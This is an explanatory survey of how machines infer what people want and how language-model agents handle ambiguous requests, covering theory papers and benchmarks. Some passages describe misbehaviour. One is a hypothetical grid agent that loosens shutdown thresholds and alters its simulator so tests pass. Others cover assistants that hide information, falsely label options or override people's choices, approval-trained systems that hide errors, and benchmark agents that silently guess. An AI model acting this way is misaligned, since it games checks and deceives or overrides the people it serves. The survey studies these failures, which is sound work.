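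Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a goal and a planner. Such a program also yields the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The empty explanations in the last two rows add only a line or two to that behaviour program, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. A realistic account has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that the realistic account is longer, but they state it only as a conjecture. The problem posed by the reversed explanation in the second row doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing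 an explanation adds little more than two minus signs, so in any reasonable programming language we can't use simplicity to choose between a goal and its opposite.

The best reply is that the proof is correct, but a learner doesn't have to start with so few assumptions. It can assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, and that they want things such as saving time or avoiding lava, not just to make certain movements. These assumptions rule out every rival explanation in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann make a large part of this reply themselves. They hope that a few weak assumptions will be enough when combined with sufficient data, and they point out that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

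The reply seems right about reversed goals, but it does not settle subtler cases. Someone who is trying to eat less sugar but takes a biscuit every afternoon may prefer the biscuit or may be giving in to temptation. Both explanations are consistent with the person doing better than chance. An answer to a question is also behaviour, so asking them helps only if the learner also assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

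Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game, either to win money or to flatter him by losing. If her mental program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls when they are poor, she wants to flatter him. But this only works if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

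Other researchers try to improve the model of the person. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attempts to do this by adding known biases by hand or learning them from data, and examines how much error in the model the inference can tolerate. Its successor, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity and wrong models, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A machine will therefore often have to act while several objectives are still possible.

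### Averaging or planning for the worst

Suppose a robot can take a short route through unknown terrain or a long route around it. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 that the terrain is harmless by the person's standards.

| Route | Harmless (0.9) | Harmful (0.1) | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −5 | 8.5 | −5 | 13 |
| Long | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

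A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, while one that plans for the worst case, like those in Lavaland, takes the long route. The long route is 0.5 worse per trip on average, because it is 2 worse in nine cases out of ten and 13 better in the tenth.

Averaging is easiest to defend when the probabilities rest on evidence and the person would notice a loss and could repair it. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips. If the terrain is harmful, it is harmful on every trip, so the losses don't even out. If nobody notices the harm, the robot earns −500. But if the person stops it after one bad trip and it takes the long route for the rest, it still earns 787. Trying the short route is then worth 979 on average, compared with 800 for always taking the long route.

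Worst-case planning makes more sense when the harm is permanent or the 0.9 is little more than a guess, as it was for lava that no training map contained. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95, the short route's average could be anywhere from 7 to 9.25, and the long route's certain 8 looks more attractive. A robot that plans for the average also switches to the long route if the chance of harm exceeds 13% or the harm is worse than −10.

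The worst-case robot ignores the probability of harm. It would take the long route even if that probability were one in a million, giving up almost 2 points per trip on average. If the long route were worth only −4, the robot would still take it, giving up a likely 14 points to avoid a possible loss of 1. A compromise is to choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the better plan. This rule picks the long route in the original example and the short one when the long route is worth −4.

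No rule for choosing actions can make up for a list of possible objectives that is too broad. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if every reward function is possible, then whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible. Worst-case planning is therefore useful only after other assumptions have ruled out most objectives.

Averaging and worst-case planning also both compare rewards across objectives, although behaviour may not determine how those rewards compare. If the robot adds 20 to both routes under the objective that makes the terrain harmful, that objective still favours the long route by 13. But the worst cases are now 10 for the short route and 8 for the long one, so the worst-case robot switches to the short route. Adding this constant doesn't change which route has the higher average, but doubling the rewards under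 the same objective does, because it lowers the short route's average to 8 and raises the long one's to 8.8. Neither change would affect the choice of a robot with only one objective, but either can change what a robot with two objectives does. The designer therefore has to fix a common reference point and scale, for instance by finding out how much of a known reward the person would give up to avoid the terrain.

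The robot could also ask the person, if an answer is worth the interruption.

### Shaping what the person sees

A machine that learns from people's choices may also control what they see when they choose. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2025) examines whether an AI assistant with exactly the same goals as a person would ever hide information from them. In the paper's model, the two share a reward function that only the person knows, and each may see only part of the situation. The assistant interferes if it gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have.

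One reason to interfere is to pass on something the assistant knows. In one example, a person chooses a version of a software package from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions work on the computer. If it can't send a message, its best option is to hide the versions that don't work. A person who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. The assistant no longer needs to interfere for this reason once it can tell the person directly.

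An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees in order to learn what they want, so interference is a risk for any method that infers goals from choices. Suppose a person has to run a job on one of two computers. They care a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so if the labels are accurate, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant falsely labels one as a graphics machine, the choice reveals which type of processor they prefer, which matters for later jobs. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive to interfere disappears if the person and the assistant can communicate freely, or if the person makes choices partly to inform the assistant. In practice, messages take effort and people misunderstand them, so some incentive may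 remain.

The assistant may also interfere because people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. From a full manual, they would learn which setting is better and by how much, while from a summary they would learn only which is better. With the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4. If they choose by the exponential formula with β at 1, they pick it 98% of the time and get 3.93 on average. With the manual, they pick it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and they get 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. This result depends on the formula's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. A real person who knows which setting is better may well choose it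 even when the difference is small.

In a simulation, an assistant could hide some of five products from a person whose choices followed the same formula. The assistant had private information about two of the products. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounted to making the choice itself. When the assistant had no private information, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff.

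These assistants interfere only for the person's benefit. Emmons and colleagues contrast them with systems trained on human approval, which can have an incentive to hide error messages, according to earlier work. Their assistant has an incentive to reveal errors. Suppose it tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log showing whether it worked, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, they run it only when the installation worked, and get 0.5 on average.

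A machine that shares a person's goal may still override their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine serving an irrational person could get more reward by taking control and making them act rationally. They acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination. A designer who wants people to keep control over their own choices would have to include that control in the objective or restrict what the machine may do.

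### Capable machines with imperfect proxies

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that an imperfect proxy becomes more dangerous as the machine optimising it becomes more capable. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety tests. A highly capable agent might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would probably never get a change accepted.

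One benchmark, the contemporary value V₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the person's goal. The other, the primordial value V̄, is the best average true reward from a perfect optimiser with an objective unrelated to that goal. The paper considers settings in which V̄ is near zero and V₀ is well above it, because a robot acting at random falls over, while a very capable one rearranges the world for an arbitrary purpose. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

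The main theorem says how much information a safe proxy has to contain about the true reward. If the machine stays at or above the threshold, then

information ≥ (1 / p) · D(V†, V̄ + σ/2)

σ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the optimiser with the unrelated objective receives, and p is the highest probability with which a capable machine could reach any single outcome it aimed for. D measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ/2. It is large when a good result would be very unlikely by luck. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives.

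The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The paper supposes that it could take terabytes to specify a single safe outcome, and that a proxy would need to cover millions or billions of them. Under those assumptions, the requirement would be impossible to meet in practice, but these figures are only illustrative.

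The theorem also needs strong assumptions:

- The true reward depends only on outcomes, and is independent of what the machine can achieve.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the machine learns about its environment.
- The machine then knows the environment and optimises the proxy perfectly.
- The value of one outcome says nothing about the value of any other.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because it would make learning from specifications almost useless. If a person avoided lava in one room, that would be no evidence about whether they want to avoid it in the next. If five weights were enough to describe the person's goal, ten yes-or-no answers about each, or 50 bits in total, would determine every weight to within a thousandth of its range. Real goals are surely more complicated than that, but also more regular than the theorem assumes.

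The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value. It argues that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. That may hold for narrow groups. But a capable machine can nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt", so p would be close to one and the bound much smaller.

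Uncertainty about the goal doesn't by itself avoid the problem. A machine that averages over its candidate objectives behaves exactly like one that maximises a single reward function, their average. If the machine stops learning, that average is a fixed proxy, a case the proof explicitly covers. The paper suggests continuing to learn from the person as a remedy, since this would break the assumption of a fixed proxy, but doesn't prove that it works.

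The other remedy is to limit how strongly the machine optimises. The paper models this as a penalty for moving away from a set of uninformed but harmless policies. The result has the same exponential form as the formula for people's choices, with the strength of optimisation in place of β. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can do better than V₀ at some strength. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and strength exist, and a designer would still have to find them. Limiting the machine also gives up some of the good it could do, much as the cautious robot gives up points on the long route.

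The argument is less clear about today's language models. The paper says its results apply to any objective that current industrial training methods produce, but also notes that companies often stop training early and deploy models that no longer explicitly optimise a reward. It leaves open whether such models still behave as if pursuing a fixed objective.

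## How language models read ambiguous requests

Researchers have to infer from a language model's behaviour how it interpreted a request, because it has no explicit list of candidate objectives whose probabilities they could inspect. They usually take a task whose intended objective they know, remove part of the description or make it vaguer, and observe what the model does.

A model may produce the wrong result because it didn't detect that the request had more than one reading, or because it did and picked the wrong one. If the response doesn't mention the guess, the person can't tell that the finished work rests on an assumption.

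### One sentence, two tasks

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues built an early test called AmbiBench. It has six tasks, and in each the reader labels sentences X or Y according to a single feature, such as whether the sentence mentions an indoor location or contains a negation. Every sentence also has a second feature that could explain its label. If the label for "The duck is in the canyon" is X, the reason could be the animal or the outdoor setting.

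In one experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences that fitted both tasks, plus an instruction that either named the relevant feature or had the name blanked out. Without the name, people and many of the models got about half the answers right, no better than guessing, except that people scored 100% on negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people and not to models. People writing ambiguous requests for each other can rely on what stands out to them both, but that may not work with a model.

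When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and trained on human feedback, and models with only one of these advantages did poorly.

Another experiment replaced the instruction with up to 20 examples and revealed the right label after each answer. The researchers compared people and models with a Bayesian oracle, a program that guesses until the examples rule out one of the tasks and then makes no mistakes. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has an even chance of ruling out one task, so after five examples both tasks still fit the examples in only one case in 16. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, who may have tired over 20 sentences, but all the models fell well short of the oracle.

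Tamkin and colleagues then trained an older model, davinci, on 272 examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The trained model matched text-davinci-002, and seemed to outperform it over the first eight examples. Training on similar examples in which only one feature varied did not improve davinci's performance. Apparently the model needed training on ambiguous cases to get better at them.

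These models are now several generations old. In Bila and colleagues' block-building game, models from 2025 usually filled the gaps in a cooperative speaker's instructions correctly. AmbiBench was also easy in one respect, because an instruction or a few more examples always settled the question. More recent benchmarks use requests that leave the question open, and they test agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools.

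### Agents that guess what to predict

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested data-science agents on requests with two valid readings. The original request in one task was to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour. The researchers renamed the column of hourly rentals "val_1", added a decoy column, "val_2", and changed the request to "predict value". The decoy contains the same numbers in a different order, arranged so that a statistical model could predict it about as well as the real column.

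The researchers did this for 51 tasks. Six automatic methods of spotting the intended column were right 49 to 63% of the time, and none was clearly better than chance. Like Alice's robot in front of the lava, the agent therefore has almost no reason to prefer one reading, given what it has seen. The researchers expect it only to recognise that it can't tell which column is right and to say so.

The table shows what five models did when nobody had invited them to ask clarifying questions. For the last three columns, a language model judged each agent's working and final answer.

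| Model | Predicted the intended column | Predicted something else | Working states the ambiguity | Working ignores it | Final answer invites correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 43% | 64% | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 47% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 59% | 2% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 39% | 42% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 63% | 30% | 41% | 4% |

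(In the remaining runs, the agent produced nothing that could be scored, or its working only hinted at the ambiguity.)

The two Gemini models usually detected the problem and went ahead anyway, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano often showed no sign of detecting it. Almost none of the final answers included a note that the user might want to change the target. This omission is the most serious part of the result, because a sentence such as "I predicted val_1; tell me if you meant val_2" would have let the user catch the error, and the set-up allowed the models to add one.

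Two of the models did worse than choosing between the columns at random, perhaps partly because some agents invented a third target. Gemini 3 Flash used background knowledge to infer that the bicycle columns were the counts of casual and registered riders from the original data. It then added them together and confidently answered with the total, which nobody had asked for.

The other half of Ambig-DS has 61 tasks in which the target is clear but the measure of success is missing. In one, the agent must predict whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original request explains that the score depends on how well the predicted probabilities rank the photographs, while the edited one mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure". An agent that submits only yes-or-no labels loses the ranking used to calculate the score.

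When a request didn't say which measure to optimise, the agents rarely noticed, and they didn't address the omission in their working in 91 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Guessing was safer here than when the columns were ambiguous. The agents optimised a suitable measure in 38 to 75% of runs, and their average score fell by only 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for ambiguous columns.

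Stoisser and colleagues count 16 to 62% of these runs as silent failures, which seems too high because it includes submissions that made no real attempt at the task, such as a constant or a copied baseline. Four of the five models made such submissions about as often after they could find out the measure as before, so ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause. Excluding these submissions, 5 to 18% of runs pursued the wrong measure.

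### Noticing when told to look

In a further condition, the agents could ask one question before starting, and another language model answered it truthfully. One instruction simply allowed a question. The other told the agent to ask only if the request and data left the intended task unclear, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the share of fully specified ones.

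| Model | Target, question allowed | Target, only if needed | Measure, question allowed | Measure, only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

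When there was no penalty for asking a question, most agents asked one whether or not they needed to. On fully specified target tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. The high rates of asking are therefore not evidence that the agents had recognised an ambiguity.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask, which is true of most of the models, but some could under the stricter instruction. Both Gemini models separated ambiguous targets from clear ones almost perfectly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did fairly well on the missing measure too. GPT-5.4 never asked about the measure under this instruction, but not asking may sometimes have been reasonable, because the instruction told it not to ask about anything it could infer, and it had pursued a suitable measure in 72% of runs without help.

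Agents that could ask questions predicted the intended column in 71 to 96% of runs, compared with 26 to 55% when they could not. So when the agents failed on the ambiguous version, it was rarely because the modelling was too hard for them.

### Leaving something out

People more often forget to mention something than supply two columns with matching numbers. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove information from long tasks in a controlled way. A language model splits a request into pieces and scores each one as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: how badly the task would fail without it, and how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces to remove are those with the highest

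priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

An essential deadline that an agent could partly guess scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while an equally essential file name that the agent couldn't guess scores 1.

The scores are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues then run agents on the shortened request several times. If every run fails, the missing piece was critical. If some runs succeed and the end results differ, the outcome depends on what the agent guesses. If every run reaches the right result, the agents could infer what was missing. The researchers discard a shortened request if it has become a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for users can leave "Find me all users", which an agent can fulfill by listing everyone.

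The final set has 285 shortened requests from three existing benchmarks. On one of them, MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every original task in at least one of three attempts. It passed 47% of the shortened versions, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. The selection of tasks partly explains the size of the drop. The researchers kept only tasks that this model and two others could do, and they included half of the shortened versions because agents had failed them. The drop shows that the missing information mattered, but not how often ordinary requests lack it.

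Opus 4.5's pass rate depended heavily on what was missing. It passed 92% of the versions that lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of a piece of jargon, but only 41% of those that lacked an input, such as a file location, and 37% of those that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold. Judging from the percentages, there were only about a dozen versions of the first kind, but the order makes sense, because a model can know what a term usually means but can't tell from general knowledge which cut-off someone has in mind.

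The agents in LHAW failed partly because they did not notice that information was missing. When they could ask questions, they did so in anywhere from 0% of runs (Gemini 3 Flash on software repairs) to 97% (GPT-5.2 on MCP-Atlas). A judging model found that they asked too little in 21 to 31% of the runs where they asked anything. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of the software repairs and still passed 79% of the shortened versions, probably because the code often showed what was needed.

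On MCP-Atlas, when models could ask questions, four of the five did slightly better on requests with two pieces missing than on requests with one missing. Opus 4.5 reached 81% with two missing and 74% with one. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference may be due to chance, or it may be that a request with two pieces missing is more obviously incomplete.

Pu and colleagues report that when they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", the agent often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make it clear that something was missing. They compared these methods using only one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

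### Is a missing detail worse than a vague one?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for "a suitable summary" of the file when the goal is ambiguous, and only names the file when the goal is missing.

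The five models tested were two from DeepSeek's V4 series, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Each model attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers scored separately whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it kept to the intended constraints, including any it had not been told, and a run had to meet both criteria to count as a success.

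| Version of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
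| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

In each pair, missing information led to less success than ambiguous information. But nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that noticed the gap and stopped to ask usually counted as having failed. The last column corrects for this by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. After this correction, a missing goal reduces success less than an ambiguous one. The correction adds 24 points for missing goals, so the agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs, since no run can gain more than one success. AM-Bench's results for goals therefore match LHAW's finding that missing information is easier to notice than a vague phrase.

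The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. For context and constraints, missing information remains worse even under that assumption.

When the context was unclear, the agents seem to have noticed a problem without resolving it. They used about 174,000 tokens (units of text) per run, compared with 107,000 on the complete version. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have spent the extra effort finding and comparing possible sources. If so, they failed more often by picking the wrong source than by overlooking that there was a choice.

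When constraints were unclear, the agents were not delayed much and asked few questions. They finished the task about as often as before but broke the constraint. When the constraint was missing, none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. Some of these failures can't fairly be called misreadings. In one scheduling task, the complete version forbids access to certain material, and the edited version drops that prohibition, leaving no sign of it in the request. LHAW's filter would treat at least some such edited tasks as new, complete tasks and discard them. Still, a careful employee follows some unstated rules, such as not using a colleague's password, and agents that kept to the constraints in under 5% of runs can't have been assuming many such rules.

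Models that did well on complete requests did not necessarily do well on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success on the complete versions but the lowest averages on the incomplete ones, at 17.0% for Sol and 13.6% for Luna. The smaller DeepSeek model had the highest average on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%. How a model handled a request also depended partly on its harness, the software around it. Models asked questions in 26.6% of the incomplete runs under the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% under the other three. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the larger DeepSeek model's success by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

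The results also varied from one attempt to the next. The smaller DeepSeek model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of the incomplete versions but all three times on only 11.0%, so a user who gets the right result once has little assurance of getting it again. Some of this variation is ordinary unreliability, but an agent that settles on a reading more or less at random would also produce it.

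### The prompt as a proxy for the intention

An agent in AM-Bench that finishes the job but breaks an unstated rule resembles a robot that follows a faulty reward function. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats the prompt as a proxy for the user's intention and argues that the two failures have the same structure.

The paper applies to ambiguous requests four known ways that optimising a proxy fails. Making code fast is normally consistent with good engineering, but an agent that pushes hard enough on speed produces code that nobody can maintain. An agent asked to maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line and check nothing. When a person asks for tests as a sign of correct code, the agent may write them without the careful work that usually accompanies them. Finally, a model that training has made agreeable complies with an ambiguous request it should have questioned.

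The comparison fits these cases well, but it doesn't fit Ambig-DS. "Predict value" doesn't score the decoy column higher than the intended one, so an agent that picks the decoy hasn't exploited anything. A reward function gives every behaviour a number, and problems arise because some of the numbers are wrong. A prompt often doesn't rank the options until someone interprets it. The agent has to interpret the prompt before it has anything to optimise, so optimising less hard would not have led it to the right column.

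For the same reason, a theorem that the paper cites doesn't apply directly to prompts. The theorem states that a proxy reward can always be hacked unless either the proxy or the true reward is constant. It is about pairs of reward functions, so it applies to a prompt only after somebody has turned the prompt into a reward function.

People leave things out of a prompt because they expect the reader to supply them, as Grice's account of conversation would predict, so a short request can be a good one. A gap in a reward function, however, is a defect, because the optimiser works only from what the formula contains. Reading a prompt as literally as one would normally read a reward function often means misreading it.

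The model's habits come from earlier training on other rewards, not from training on the prompt. A flaw in those rewards can later cause the model to misread a request, as with the agreeable model. A more carefully worded prompt would not remove that flaw.

### What developers tell their models to do

The October 27 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, lists misunderstanding the task as one way an assistant can end up pursuing the wrong goal. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should also follow the chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions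 apply in a situation.

An assistant can decide whether to act on an ambiguous request by checking how much the outcome depends on its guess about what the user meant. Suppose a user might want some files either sorted or deleted. Moving them into a folder is tolerable in both cases and easy to undo, so the assistant can do it without being sure which the user meant. It can't delete them with the same uncertainty, because that would be disastrous if the user wanted them sorted. The assistant needs only a rough idea of how much would go wrong if its guess were mistaken, not exact probabilities for the two readings.

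By this test, the choice of a column in Ambig-DS is an extremely sensitive assumption. Runs that predicted the intended column scored 0.70 to 0.85 on average, while the others scored 0.13 to 0.17. Yet GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, invited the user to correct its choice in only 4% of runs. The rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and their actual behaviour can fall well short of that.

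Anthropic and OpenAI have both written specifications for their models, and both tell the reader to interpret the details in the light of a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, and takes precedence over its other guidance. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice, and wants Claude to recognise that the deeper intention behind them is for it to behave safely and ethically. The preamble of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly helps to resolve doubts about how to apply the rest of the document.

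In one of the constitution's examples, an operator tells Claude to speak only in formal English. If a user then asks for French, it isn't clear whether the operator cared about the language or only about the formal tone. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary, advises operators who want English even when users ask for another language to say so explicitly. The commentary also considers users who bring general coding questions to a product built for something else. It argues that the model should mostly help them, because the operator could have forbidden this and chose not to.

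The strength of that inference from what somebody could have said depends on whether they thought of the case. Suppose the two meanings of "formal English" start out equally likely, and half the operators who want English regardless of the user's language would add "even if users write in another language". Seeing the instruction without those words then lowers the probability that the operator wants English regardless from 0.50 to 0.33. But if only one in five of these operators thought of a user who writes in French, only one in ten would add the words, and the probability falls only to 0.47. The operator's silence about French is then almost as weak as evidence as Alice's silence about lava.

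### Whether the form of a request counts as evidence

A user can give a model a rule, an example or a correction, and that choice might be evidence of what they want. None of these four benchmarks tests whether models use that evidence. AmbiBench comes closest because it conveys the same tasks by instruction and by example. But the researchers chose which form each reader got, so the form revealed nothing about the task. AM-Bench, Ambig-DS and LHAW change what a request contains but do not compare a rule with an example or a correction.

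To test whether a model infers the task partly from how a person specifies it, researchers would have to keep the content of the request the same and change its form. For example, a user who wants short paragraphs in a long report could say so at the start, paste in a page they like, or split one long paragraph in the model's draft. The stated instruction plainly covers the whole report, but the user may have chosen the page for its tone, and the split may apply only to that paragraph. Researchers could check whether the model generalises differently from the three forms, and whether the differences match what people would infer.

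Models may respond differently to different forms of a request without inferring anything from the user's choice, because they also react to form for unrelated reasons. In AmbiBench, a model called T0++ gave invalid answers when an arrow came before the label, but not when the same material was set out as questions and answers. A better test would vary the options the user had. If the model is told that this user's software only allows them to paste in samples, it should no longer treat the fact that they pasted one as evidence, just as a correction is weaker evidence about the goal when the person couldn't reach the off switch. A model that merely reacts to the format would treat the sample the same way whether or not the user had other options.

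## Asking the person which task they mean

When several objectives are still possible, a robot can ask the person which one they have in mind. An answer usually helps, but answering takes the person's time, so the robot has to decide whether to ask and what to ask.

### What an answer is worth

The robot that had to choose between a short and a long route was 90% sure that the terrain on the short one was harmless. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is the short route, which is worth 8.5 on average. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can take the short route when the terrain is harmless, for 10, and the long route when it isn't, for 8. This averages 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 8 = 9.8. The answer adds 1.3, so asking is better if the interruption lowers the value by less than that.

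The value of the question depends on how likely the robot thinks harm is:

| Chance that the terrain is harmful | Best average without asking | Average with a truthful answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.85 | 9.98 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 8.50 | 9.80 | 1.30 |
| 13% | 8.05 | 9.74 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 8.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 8.00 | 8.20 | 0.20 |

The question is worth most when the two routes look about equally good. The robot is more uncertain about the terrain at 50%, but there it would take the long route anyway and could lose at most 2 by doing so. Having a safe alternative also limits the value of asking. If harm were worth −50 instead of −5, the question in the original example would be worth 1.8, hardly more than before, because the robot would take the long route without asking.

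One answer can serve many trips. Over 100 trips, it is worth 130 if nobody would notice the harm, but only 1.3 if the owner would notice the first bad trip and stop the robot, because not asking then risks only that trip. If the owner answers wrongly one time in ten, the value of asking for a single trip falls from 1.3 to 0.99.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of comparison to language model agents, weighing the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. They object to methods that ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because the stakes vary. An agent that is 90% sure should probably guess in a word game but ask before making a medical diagnosis. The comparison requires an estimate of how much an interruption burdens the user, in the same units as the reward, and users rarely supply one.

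### Which question splits the candidates best

To find the most valuable question, a robot would have to work out its best plan after every possible answer to every possible question. Many methods use a simpler measure, expected information gain, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the objective. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ P · log₂ P, counted in bits. Eight equally likely objectives have an entropy of 3 bits, since three perfect yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. The gain from a question q is

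gain(q) = H(before) − Σ P(a) · H(after answer a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, prove that among questions with the same number of answers, the most informative one divides equally likely candidates into groups of equal size. Suppose there are N candidates and n of them fit a given answer. That answer has a probability of n/N and leaves log₂ n bits of uncertainty, so the gain is

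log₂ N − Σ (n/N) · log₂ n = −Σ (n/N) · log₂ (n/N)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the answer itself, which is highest when every answer is equally likely. With eight candidates, the possible yes-or-no questions compare like this:

| How the question divides the candidates | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 |
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 |

If there are eight equally likely candidates, asking about one of them has a one in eight chance of identifying the task, and otherwise rules out only that candidate. If the candidates aren't equally likely, the question should divide them into two groups of equal probability instead of equal size, so asking about a single candidate works well when that candidate has a probability of one half.

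A question with eight answers could identify the objective immediately and gain all 3 bits, but the person would have to read every option. Kobalczyk and colleagues prefer questions with a few answers for this reason. They also subtract a penalty from each question's gain. In their experiments, the penalty is the same for every question and the number of questions is fixed, so the penalty doesn't affect what the model asks or when it stops.

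Information gain can favour a useless question. Suppose the robot choosing between the two routes also thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer a green or a blue status light. Asking about the light gains 1 bit and asking about the terrain gains only 0.47, although a wrong guess about the terrain would be far worse. Information gain suits a robot that will face many tasks it can't foresee, because any part of the objective may matter later. A robot with one decision to make should instead calculate how the answer would change that decision.

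### Choosing the type of feedback to request

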